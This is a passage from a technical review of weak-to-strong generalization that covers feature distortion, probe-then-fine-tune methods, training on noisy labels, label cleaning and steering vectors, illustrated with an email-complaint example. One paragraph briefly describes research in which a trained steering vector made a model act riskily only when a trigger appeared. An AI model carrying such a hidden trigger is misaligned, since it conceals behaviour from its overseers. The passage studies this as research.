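$$f(x) = v^\top B x,$$

where the matrix *B* turns an input *x* into features and *v* is the head. For squared error on one training example with label *y*, the gradient on *B* is

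$$2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top.$$

After one step, the features of any other input $x'$ have therefore changed by

$$-2\eta\,(v^\top B x - y)\,(x\cdot x')\,v.$$

This change always points along *v*, and its size depends on the error on the training example and on how similar the two inputs are. The first step therefore moves the features only along the complaint direction if *v* starts as that direction. If *v* starts at zero, the features do not move until the head has moved away from zero.

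If an input $x'$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, so that $x \cdot x' = 0$, training doesn't change its features. But all inputs share the same head, which adapts to the new features of the training inputs and then fits the unchanged features of $x'$ badly. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

It can happen even when pretraining has supplied exactly the right feature. Suppose an email consists of two numbers, one for open dissatisfaction and one for sarcastic dissatisfaction, and its true complaint score is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. The model has one feature, with weights $b = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, so the correct head is $v = 1$. All the training emails are openly worded, with $x_2 = 0$. Training then leaves $b_2$ at 0.8 and, for small learning rates, keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant, which determines where each start leads:

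| Starting head | Final head | Final $b_1$ | Score of an open complaint (true score 0.6) | Score of a sarcastic complaint (true score 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.55 |

All three models fit the training emails perfectly, but only the one that started from the correct head handles sarcasm correctly. The head that started from 2 pointed in the right direction but had the wrong length. Early stopping doesn't help the head that started from zero, because it rises from 0 to 0.67 and never reaches the correct value of 1.

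Kumar and colleagues measure how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the true one, $v_\star$, by the head alignment error,

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|.$$

For the three starts in the table it is 1, 0 and 3. Their Theorem 3.3 states that at every moment of fine-tuning, the squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ on out-of-distribution data (data from a different distribution than the training data) satisfies

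$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest amount by which the new data vary in any direction, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The model has *k* features, $w_\star$ is the true input-to-output weight vector, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. If those features are good, a badly aligned head always leaves some error on unfamiliar data, no matter how long the model trains.

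A small $\varphi$ makes the theorem's lower bound on the error small, but the theorem still allows the error itself to be large. Even a head with exactly the wrong sign, $v_0 = -v_\star$, has $\varphi = 0$.

Kumar and colleagues prove one positive result, Proposition 3.7, for perfect pretrained features. The out-of-distribution error is zero throughout fine-tuning if the head starts from a linear probe fitted to the training data, but stays above zero if the head starts at random. With perfect features and correct labels, the probe already fits all the data, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Probing alone would therefore do just as well. Kumar and colleagues present the proposition as a first step, and they could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect features.

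### The image experiments, and what weak labels change

The method that follows from this theory is linear probing then fine-tuning, or LP-FT. One fits the head on frozen features, then trains the whole network from that head. Kumar and colleagues tested it on ten distribution shifts in image classification, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe. The averages were:

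| Method | Same distribution as training | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The features also changed as predicted. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones, and LP-FT moved both about 20 times less. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

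LP-FT beat fine-tuning by 0.6 points on data from the training distribution. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly test on that kind of data, so even if the result carried over in full, the expected gain in PGR would be small. Gains would be larger in cases like training on easy emails and testing on hard ones.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that it carries over. Kumar and colleagues used true labels both to fit the probe and to fine-tune. The theory requires a head close to $v_\star$, but a probe fitted to weak labels may be far away. In the example with *t* and *s*, such a probe is 37 degrees from the true direction when the supervisor is right in 60% of conflicts, and 53 degrees from it when the supervisor is right in 40%. A direction from another source might start closer, but fine-tuning on wrong labels would still move it, because Proposition 3.7 relies on a correct head having no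 training error, and a correct head has a lot of training error on weak labels.

How much that matters depends partly on the head's confidence. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula for feature changes to deep networks. It splits each update into three factors: a slowly changing one that reflects how similarly the network treats two examples, a direction set by the head, and an "energy", which is the gap between the label and the predicted probability. The paper bounds the total movement of the features by a multiple of the average energy at the start of training.

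With weak labels, much of this energy comes from the supervisor's mistakes. If a head is right about every email with 90% confidence and 77.5% of the labels are correct, each correct label contributes a gap of 0.1 and each wrong one a gap of 0.9. The 22.5% of labels that are wrong therefore supply 72% of the energy. If the mistakes are random, lowering the head's confidence to 77.5% balances the pushes from right and wrong labels. But in the first version of the example with *t* and *s*, 89% of the mistakes fall on emails where wording and content conflict. These mistakes keep pushing the model towards anger at any level of confidence.

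### Shortcuts in probe-started training

The head that starts LP-FT can itself rely on a shortcut. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, studied this using "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple features even when more complex ones would generalize better. They built images that join a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit. Each of the ten object classes had its own digit, which matched the photograph in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The label always followed the photograph. At test time, Trivedi and colleagues paired digits and photographs at random and took the photographs from another dataset, so a model that relied on digits did badly:

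| Method | 95% match in training | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

When the digit and photograph always matched, they predicted the labels equally well. Fine-tuning from an ordinary head produced a model that relied mostly on the digit, while fine-tuning from the probe kept most of the probe's reliance on the photograph. This resembles the email example without conflicts and is encouraging for the idea of choosing where training starts. At a 95% match, further training improved on the probe, because the mismatched images were correctly labelled and showed which feature determined the label.

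A weak supervisor might label those mismatched images by their digits. The most informative examples in the training set would then become the most harmful ones. Trivedi and colleagues did not test this case.

Three variants of LP-FT are meant to make the probe itself less dependent on the shortcut. The first trains the probe to give stable predictions when its input features shift slightly in the most disruptive direction. The second shifts the features in whichever direction makes the probe most uncertain. The third trains several sparse probes together and averages their weights. These variants raised accuracy on the randomly paired images by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT.

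The benefits were less consistent on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the variants raised average accuracy under distribution shift from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%, compared with 87.5% for plain fine-tuning. They made little difference to this accuracy on two other datasets.

Trivedi and colleagues recommend correcting the probe before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can preserve a bad start as well as a good one. Every update to the features passes through the head, so if the starting head relies entirely on a simple feature, the gradient may never reach the more complex ones. Their LP-FT results also depended on keeping the model near its start. LP-FT needed very small learning rates on the two datasets where it clearly beat fine-tuning under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10, where the features had to change more, fine-tuning did about as well or better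 on most measures.

### Probe-started training in language models

The case for LP-FT is weaker in language models. Tomihari and Sato compared it with fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, an older and fairly small model, again with true labels. LP-FT was better by 0.3 to 3.2 points on five of eight standard language tasks, slightly worse on two and equal on one. They also trained the model to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. Average accuracy was about 0.7 points higher with LP-FT than with fine-tuning, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Probing alone was 6.5 points worse than fine-tuning, the reverse of the pattern in images. The model's frozen features were apparently not good enough for the theory's main assumption to hold.

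Their explanation of why LP-FT changes features less is useful for anyone choosing a starting head. The usual account is that the probe has already reduced the training error. Tomihari and Sato add that probing makes the head much longer. To change the head's output $w\cdot h$ by an amount $\Delta$ without changing the head, training must move the features by at least

$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\|w\|},$$

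so a head that is ten times as long can get by with a tenth of the movement. On the Amazon reviews, probing increased the norm of the head from about 1 to 120. Fine-tuning from there moved the features by 2.3 on average, compared with 19.4 from an ordinary start. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the starting head by factors between 0.1 and 100, longer heads almost always led to smaller changes.

The scale of a starting direction thus controls how much of the pretrained representation survives. A long head preserves more of it but is overconfident, and with weak labels it gives more of the initial energy to the labeling mistakes. But changing the features less does not always improve accuracy. Ren and colleagues pretrained an image model on ImageNet, fitted a new head for varying lengths of time, and then fine-tuned the whole network on a smaller dataset. Accuracy was highest when they stopped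 fitting the head before it converged. A head that already fits the training data perfectly leaves little energy to adapt the features, while a random head first moves them in inconsistent directions. Ren and colleagues suggest fitting the head for several lengths of time and comparing the results on validation data, which for weak-label training would ideally have true labels.

There is further evidence that ordinary fine-tuning uses directions unaided. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took facts that a model knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. If "Europe" became "crab", they trained the model to answer "crab" for Paris, then tested whether it also answered "crab" for Munich. They did this for 70 kinds of fact and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The better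 a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations before fine-tuning, the better the new answers generalized, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The model's ability to recall the original facts predicted generalization less well.

This is a correlation, and the training labels were correct rather than weak. But it suggests a problem for the proposal: fine-tuning may already build on a concept that is easy to read linearly, and there may be no good direction to start from for a concept that isn't. The most promising remaining cases are those like complaints and anger, where both concepts are easy to read and the classifier might learn the wrong one.

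Theory offers little help with such cases so far. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the theoretical literature on fine-tuning from pretrained weights as limited, and notes that much of it leaves out the learning of new features. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) derives exact results for a very simple network in which every input has its own chain of weights. A smaller initial scale in the earlier layers lets that network reuse its pretrained features and also refine them. This agrees with the experiments that the relative scale of the layers matters a great deal, but it concerns the scale before pretraining, which a researcher who adds a head to a finished model can no longer change.

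### Stopping early on weak labels

The advantage of a good start may be temporary, so it matters whether early stopping works with weak labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that it can. Their inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The weak supervisor can learn only the easy signals and guesses on inputs that have only hard ones. It labels inputs with both correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from those inputs. In the email example, these would be complaints that are both angry and sarcastic.

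With enough data, the student at some point early in training predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled. In a simulation with an 85% accurate supervisor and 20,000 weakly labelled examples, the student became almost perfectly accurate, then got worse as it fit the wrong labels. With 2,000 examples it beat the supervisor without early stopping, and with 75 it did no better than the supervisor.

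The student in this theory starts from small random weights, so early stopping can work without a chosen starting direction. But the proof assumes that inputs with both signals are common enough to outweigh the mislabelled ones. In the example with *t* and *s*, the supervisor gets most of the conflicting cases wrong, so a student that starts from zero relies on anger from the first step, and early stopping would help only if the student started from a good direction.

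*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds a similar dependence on when training stops when only the head trains. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. With other stopping times and other targets, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

Training for too long can also strengthen simplicity bias, even with correct labels. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that a small network's features cluster around a few directions early in training. They show that the bias grows stronger later in training for one family of datasets. Their experiments on images that pair digits with photographs support the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better than features from the end.

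A small set of correct labels can be enough to find the stopping point. In the example where the good start lasts 75 steps, the student's true accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If the company checks twelve random emails by hand, a student that has switched to anger has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting them all right. Real declines are usually smaller and more gradual, and detecting a drop of a few points takes hundreds of checked emails or more.

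## Tests of probe-based starts on weak and noisy labels

Burns and colleagues tried LP-FT in their weak-to-strong experiments and found no improvement over plain fine-tuning. They report this in two sentences, without numbers, in an appendix that mostly lists failed methods. They call the experiments preliminary and say some of the methods might still work with better tuning, so this direct test is only weak evidence against probe-based starts. More detailed evidence comes from experiments that used probes differently in weak-label training, and from image classifiers trained on noisy labels.

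### LP-FT on weak labels

The plain fine-tuning runs took their initial head from the output weights for the tokens "0" and "1" rather than starting from a random one. Those weights are a good start only if the input asks for one of those answers. For experiments without fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for a 1 or a 0, but they do not mention using such prompts for fine-tuning. If they did use them, a probe would have had little left to improve; otherwise, it would have started well ahead but lost its lead by the end of training.

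Burns and colleagues do not state which labels they fitted the probe to. They presumably used the weak ones, since the method has to work where true labels are unavailable. If so, the probe had no information that ordinary training lacked. They do not report starting a head from trusted labels on easy examples or from CCS.

A small benefit would also have been easy to miss. Even with true labels, Tomihari and Sato found gains of at most 3.2 points on language tasks, and a few untuned runs with weak labels might not show a difference of that size.

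Burns and colleagues also tried restraining the student with stronger weight decay, dropout, averaging the weights over the course of training, and LoRA, which restricts the change in each layer to a low-rank matrix. None of these brought a significant improvement either. They point out that their students were bad at copying the weak labels, so regularization may matter more for students that copy well. LP-FT may have failed for a related reason. It is meant to protect pretrained features from damage, but in these models weak-label training made the correct concept easier to read with a linear probe.

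### A good start that weak labels undid

The chess experiments in the same paper come closer to showing how weak labels can damage a good starting point. The pretraining data included chess games, and the student writes its move as text, so it starts with whatever chess skill it gained in pretraining. Burns and colleagues trained each student on 50,000 puzzles labelled by a smaller model. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than they were before fine-tuning.

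The earlier calculation with complaints and anger predicts this kind of loss when training continues long enough on labels that favour the wrong answer. The chess runs lasted five epochs with no early stopping, while the language runs lasted two epochs and used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. A shorter chess run might have preserved more of the original skill. Still, if weak labels can undo a start that contains everything the model knows about chess, a single direction in the classifier head is unlikely to be safer.

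### Probes as predictors, filters and labellers

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used probes in three other ways in weak-to-strong experiments with open models. The team trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B for 25 language datasets, then set aside four on which every model scored almost perfectly. On each of the other 21, plain training on the weak labels produced a student better than its supervisor.

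The team then fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels, using activations from the middle of the student: a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example according to the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. In one experiment, the team used the probe's predictions as the final answers. In another, it dropped the 10% of training examples on which the probe and the weak label disagreed most, and fine-tuned the student on the rest. In a third, it replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions and fine-tuned the student on those. Each approach occasionally beat plain training, but all did badly on many datasets.

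None of these experiments started a classifier head from a probe. A bad probe used for relabelling does harm until the last training step, because it changes the labels the student is trained to match, whereas training can correct a bad starting head. The results therefore don't show that starting from a probe would hurt. But they weaken the case for starting from a probe fitted to weak labels, because on many datasets such a probe was a worse classifier than the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

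EleutherAI's probe experiments also test salience fairly directly. EleutherAI describes weak-to-strong generalization in Bayesian terms, where the data favour the supervisor's heuristics but the student has a stronger prior for the true concept. Increasing a probe's regularization penalty, or averaging over more neighbours in a nearest-neighbour probe, pushes the probe towards whatever stands out most in the activations. If the true concept stood out more than the supervisor's mistakes, stronger regularization should have helped. The team varied both settings and the layer, and found no combination that was clearly better. On most datasets, the nearest-neighbour probe got steadily worse as the number of neighbours rose above 50.

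In a related attempt, EleutherAI trained a student on weak labels, had it relabel its own training data, and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The team suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, but notes that larger models may behave differently. The failure of a few methods is limited evidence for such a ceiling, since Wen and colleagues' AI agents later found methods that did far better than existing ones on chat preferences.

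### Fine-tuning after probing on noisy images

Results for fine-tuning from a probe fitted to wrong labels are available only for images. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10N, which consists of the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. It has several sets of labels, the worst of which is 40% wrong. They fitted a probe to frozen features from three pretrained models, then fine-tuned the whole network from that probe. The table gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

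| Pretrained features | Clean labels | Aggregated human labels | Worst human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 90.2% → 95.9% | 89.2% → 92.0% | 85.3% → 71.9% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 92.5% → 94.1% | 91.8% → 89.1% | 87.9% → 65.0% |
| DINOv2 (small), self-supervised | 96.1% → 98.2% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 91.1% → 67.4% |

With clean labels, fine-tuning improved on the probe every time, but with the worst labels it lowered the score by 13 to 24 points. The experiment didn't include fine-tuning from an ordinary head, so it doesn't show whether starting from the probe reduced that drop.

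The theory in the same paper helps to explain which label errors a student can overcome. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the true label of example *x* is "complaint", and let $\tilde\eta(x)$ be the probability that its weak label is. Zhu and colleagues define the relative signal strength at *x* as

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\ 0\right\}.$$

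The signal strength is 1 when the weak labels are as decisive as the true ones, and 0 when the more likely weak label is the wrong one. In the earlier example, it is 0.9 for emails where wording and content agree. Where they conflict, it is 0.2 if the supervisor labels 60% of those emails correctly, and 0 if the supervisor labels 40% correctly.

Suppose the signal is strong everywhere except on a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a learner that ignores the noise has at most $\varepsilon$ more error than the best possible classifier, provided it can express the best classifier for the noisy labels. They also prove that, with two classes, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee less than $\varepsilon/2$ extra error across all such problems. In the example with 40%, half the emails have no signal, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Ordinary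 training ends with an error of 50%, and no method trained only on the same labels could guarantee less than 25%.

This limit applies to a head that starts from a probe on weak labels, because everything in the head comes from those labels and the inputs. A direction from trusted labels adds other information, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The theorem is consistent with a student doing better on a particular task, which may happen because of a pretrained model's existing bias toward one concept over another.

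The human labels in CIFAR-10N are much easier to learn from than those in this example. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even in the worst set, the more likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of the images. Correct labels on similar images therefore outnumber most mistakes, and a linear probe on features from a larger DINOv2 model reached 95.7%. The collapse after fine-tuning probably happened because the full network could memorize individual mistakes, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do.

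A language model trained on each weak label two or three times has less opportunity to memorize the labels, but a weak supervisor's mistakes follow patterns that a student can learn without memorizing anything. Burns and colleagues compared random and patterned mistakes using synthetic labels of equal accuracy. The student often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random. When the mistakes fell on the longest inputs, an easy pattern to learn, the student began to copy them much sooner than it copied a real weak model's mistakes.

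### Cleaning the labels in between

If a probe can tolerate wrong labels and full fine-tuning can't, one option is to let the probe find the wrong labels before fine-tuning begins. Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, call their version of this TURN. They first fit a linear head to frozen features, using a loss of

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

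where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label and *q* is a constant. Compared with the usual logistic loss, this multiplies each example's influence by $p^{\,q}$. If *q* is 0.5, a label that the model considers only 1% likely has a tenth of its usual influence.

Next, they compute the ordinary loss of every training example under this head. Mislabelled images tend to have higher losses than correctly labelled ones, so they fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses within each class and keep the examples that probably belong to the lower curve. They take the same number from each class, fine-tune the whole model on them for one epoch, and repeat the selection with the updated model.

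The hardest test used the 100-class CIFAR-100 images with 90% of the labels flipped at random. The following accuracies are from the end of training, for two pretrained vision models:

| Training steps | ViT-B/16 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 49.6% | 27.5% |
| Probe alone (with the modified loss) | 80.9% | 61.1% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning on all labels | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| Cleaning and fine-tuning, no probe | 45.5% | 30.1% |
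| Probe, one round of cleaning, fine-tuning | 83.0% | 60.8% |
| Probe, cleaning before every epoch, fine-tuning | 83.3% | 72.2% |

Comparing the first and third rows approximates the test that Zhu and colleagues left out. Starting from a probe improved CLIP by 20 points but made ViT-B/16 about 4 points worse, so a probe start can reduce the damage from noisy labels but doesn't do so reliably. In both models, fine-tuning on all the labels lost much of the probe's accuracy.

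Cleaning prevented that loss. The full procedure gained 2 points over the probe alone for ViT-B/16 and 11 for CLIP, less than the increase from the third row to the last. Cleaning without a probe was hardly better than no cleaning for CLIP and slightly worse for ViT-B/16. The probe apparently helped most by identifying good labels. In a run with a third model under the same noise, TURN kept about 13% of the images, and 91% of those had correct labels.

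Random flips are the easiest errors to find, because the correct class remains far more common than any single wrong one. TURN also did well when 40% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image. ViT-B/16 reached 87.8% accuracy with TURN and 62.1% with plain fine-tuning. On two large datasets with naturally occurring errors, TURN beat plain fine-tuning of the same model by about 1 point and 3 points.

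When a supervisor's errors are systematic, cleaning can make the labels worse. Suppose we fit a probe to the weak labels in the email example and drop every email whose label differs from the probe's prediction. If the supervisor is right in 60% of the conflicting cases, the probe follows the content of the email, and cleaning keeps 77.5% of the emails, all correctly labelled. If the supervisor is right in only 40%, the probe follows the wording. Cleaning still keeps 77.5% of the emails, but the share of correct labels falls from 67.5% to 61.3%, because the dropped emails include every calm complaint that the supervisor labelled correctly.

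A direction from another source avoids this problem if it makes different mistakes from the supervisor. In the earlier email example, the direction is right about 80% of the time and the supervisor about 70%. If their errors are independent, about 90% of the labels they agree on are correct. When this agreement is used to select or weight examples, the direction affects what the student learns from at every step, so its influence doesn't fade as a starting head's can. Wen and colleagues' agents used the same idea when they weighted examples by agreement with a label-free direction.

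Simpler filters have done less well on weak labels. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. EleutherAI's filter, which relied on a probe fitted to the weak labels, generally did worse than no filter. Dropping examples leaves less training data, and when most labels are correct, a filter may not remove enough mistakes to make up for that loss.

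Fine-tuning on noisy labels need not be harmful if the training method allows for noise. In *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) combined self-supervised image features with six methods designed for noisy labels, and found that fine-tuning the features worked better than freezing them. However, the noise was synthetic, and three of the six methods used a set of correctly labelled images equal to 2% of the training data. A supervisor that makes systematic errors is a harder problem, and true labels may be unavailable.

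### Prompts and unlabelled text

There are simpler ways than a chosen direction to make a concept stand out to the student before training, and some have better results. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, placed two labelled examples before every input while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on weak labels. In the email example, the company would show the model two emails marked 1 or 0 before each email it has to classify.

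Mallen and Belrose measured the benefit at fixed labelling budgets, pricing a true label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. With $65, enough for 650 weak labels, the two examples in the prompt raised average accuracy on three datasets from 70% to 75%. With larger budgets, the gain was 0 to 2 points, within the variation between runs. Whether the labels in the prompt were weak or true made little difference, so the examples seem to help by showing the model what kind of question it is answering. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more salient in the model's activations, but the accuracy figures alone can't establish that.

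Mallen and Belrose started their Llama models from random heads, which leaves more room for a better starting point to help than in the setup of Burns and colleagues. They couldn't attach a new head to GPT-4o-mini, so they used the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge questions, after ten training examples with true labels, while Llama 3 8B did not reliably reach that score with 1,024. They note that the existing output weights may have helped, but GPT-4o-mini also differs from Llama 3 8B in its later training, its fine-tuning procedure and probably its size.

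Prompts that contain labelled examples would work well with answer-word heads. If the examples are labelled 1 and 0, a head that starts from the weights for those two tokens initially gives the answer the model would give from the examples alone. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave their student models five weakly labelled examples without fine-tuning, and the largest models roughly matched or beat those fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the extra confidence loss was generally still better. Neither paper reports weak-label fine-tuning that combines example prompts with a head made from the matching answer words.

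Another method uses unlabelled text. In their reward modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the dataset, ignoring which replies people had preferred, and then trained it on weak preference labels. They built on an earlier finding that a language model trained on unlabelled online reviews develops a salient representation of sentiment. The company could likewise train its model to predict the text of its archive of unsorted emails before training it on weak labels.

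This extra step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, on a task where plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The ceiling model received the same extra training, so the comparison is fair. Stopping at the best point, as measured with true labels, brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. Some of the gain may have come from leakage, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies. Extra training on the data could also help for reasons unrelated to the salience of one concept. Even so, this is a measured improvement on weak labels, and LP-FT has not yet produced one in the same setting.

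### Putting the true labels last

The evidence favours using a small number of true labels to fit a probe after weak-label fine-tuning, rather than to find a starting direction before it. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, a probe fitted to true labels reached 78% after weak-label fine-tuning, against 72% before. The probe fitted after fine-tuning also did noticeably better than the weakly trained student did with its own head.

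The email example shows why this order can work. A student trained by the worse supervisor answers according to anger, but its features still include whether the email is a complaint. A few correctly labelled emails in which wording and content conflict are enough for the new head to learn which feature to use. If the same labels had been used to set the starting head, training on the weak labels would have overridden them after about 75 steps. Using them last avoids this because no training on weak labels follows. Burns and colleagues connect their result to similar findings on misleading cues, where a model's outputs are heavily biased but the right concept is still easy to read from its activations.

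Mallen and Belrose also used the true labels last, but to fine-tune the whole model rather than fit a probe. With a budget of $257, the best mix was about nine weak labels for every true one, or roughly a hundred true labels or somewhat more, and accuracy averaged 77%. Using the true labels on the examples the weakly trained student was least certain about raised accuracy to 79%, though this difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

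People can often label only easy examples reliably, and results from training on such examples are mixed. Burns and colleagues trained models with true labels on only easy chess puzzles. On hard puzzles, these models did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. In preliminary tests on language tasks, with examples ranked by difficulty by GPT-4, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well to harder examples. Whether a company can rely on a few hundred blatant complaints as training data may therefore depend on how similar sarcastic complaints are to them.

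## Adding or removing a direction while the model trains

Unlike a starting head, a direction added to the activations or projected out of them acts at every training step. No published experiment appears to do either while training on weak labels. The existing experiments used training answers that were either correct or deliberately chosen to teach the model something unwanted, so any conclusion about weak labels has to be inferred from how the interventions work.

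Steering turns the activation *h* into $h + \alpha v$, and the effect on the finished model depends on what happens to the vector *v* after training:

| Variant | During training | In the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector kept | A fixed vector is added | The same vector is still added |
| Vector removed | A fixed vector is added | Only the changes to the weights remain |
| Trainable bias | The vector is the starting value of a bias that training adjusts | The adjusted bias remains |
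| Vector trained into the weights | Nothing is added, but an extra loss term rewards activations that point along the vector | The changed weights remain |

### What a constant vector can change

Suppose the company adds the complaint direction to the last activations, just before a linear head. The score of an email becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v) + b = w\cdot h + b + \alpha\, w\cdot v.$$

The last term is the same for every email. If it is 0.5, every score rises by 0.5 and the ranking of the emails doesn't change. The vector raises the complaint score of every email without helping to distinguish complaints from other emails, and training can cancel the increase by lowering *b* by 0.5. With several classes, the constant can differ between classes, but it is still the same for every email.

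The vector barely affects what the head learns, either. Each training step now changes *w* by

$$\eta\sum_i (y_i-p_i)(h_i+\alpha v),$$

and the extra part is $\alpha v$ times the sum of the errors $y_i-p_i$. That sum is zero once the offset fits the labels. In the earlier example, where a student weighs an email's content *t* against its wording *s*, adding a constant to *s* therefore leaves the best-fitting weights as they were, and the student relies on anger just as much. Removing the vector after training then lowers every score by $\alpha\, w\cdot v$, which can push borderline complaints below the cut-off.

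Adding a vector perpendicular to a head's weights *w* can still change the head's scores if the model normalizes activations first. Most language models rescale the last activations before the output layer, which roughly means dividing each activation vector by its length. For example, if *w* = (1, 0) and two emails have activations (3, 4) and (1, 1), they score 0.60 and 0.71 after division by length. If we add (0, 2) to both activations first, they score 0.45 and 0.32, which reverses their order. Without the normalization, the added vector would have changed neither score.

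A vector added in the middle of the model passes through nonlinear layers, so its effect depends on the model's input. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the vector raises the unit's input by 1 for every email, the unit's output doesn't change for an email where its input was −3, but rises by 0.5 where it was −0.5 and by 1 where it was 2.

Attention can make the effect even more selective. In an attention layer, the better a token's query vector matches an earlier token's key vector, the more information the token takes from that earlier token. Adding a constant vector changes the query, which can raise the attention paid to a particular word whenever that word occurs. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found preliminary evidence of this in Gemma 3 12B. They trained a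 single vector that, when added at the last token of every prompt, made the model choose risky options only if the prompt contained a trigger. It worked almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. When they restored the original queries at that token, the trigger stopped working.

A mid-layer vector could thus raise the scores of complaints more than those of other emails, depending on the later layers. Unlike the vector Wang and colleagues found by training, a complaint direction computed from class averages is not guaranteed to have this effect.

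A more direct way to make complaints stand out is to let the size of the addition depend on the email. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which is about image generators, points out that the smallest version of LoRA does this: it adds a fixed direction, weighted by how strongly the input matches a second vector. If both are the complaint direction *w*, with length one, then

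$$h' = h + \beta\,(w\cdot h)\,w,$$

which stretches the differences between emails along *w* by a factor of $1+\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, a head learns to use the stretched feature four times as fast, because the gradient on its weight doubles and each unit of weight counts for twice as much. But this changes only the speed of learning. If the labels favour anger, the student still ends up relying on anger, unless a penalty on large weights makes the stretched feature permanently cheaper to use.

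### Why adding a vector can teach the opposite

Constant vectors instead suit general tendencies that affect all of a model's outputs, such as flattery or caution. The vector's sign matters, and the intuitive choice between adding and subtracting it can be wrong.

Suppose the training data reward a total shift of 2 along *v*. The added vector supplies $\alpha$ of it and the weights supply *u*. With a squared loss, each step changes *u* by

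$$\eta\,(2-\alpha-u),$$

so *u* settles at $2-\alpha$:

| Vector added during training | Shift the weights learn | Total if the vector stays | Total once it is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

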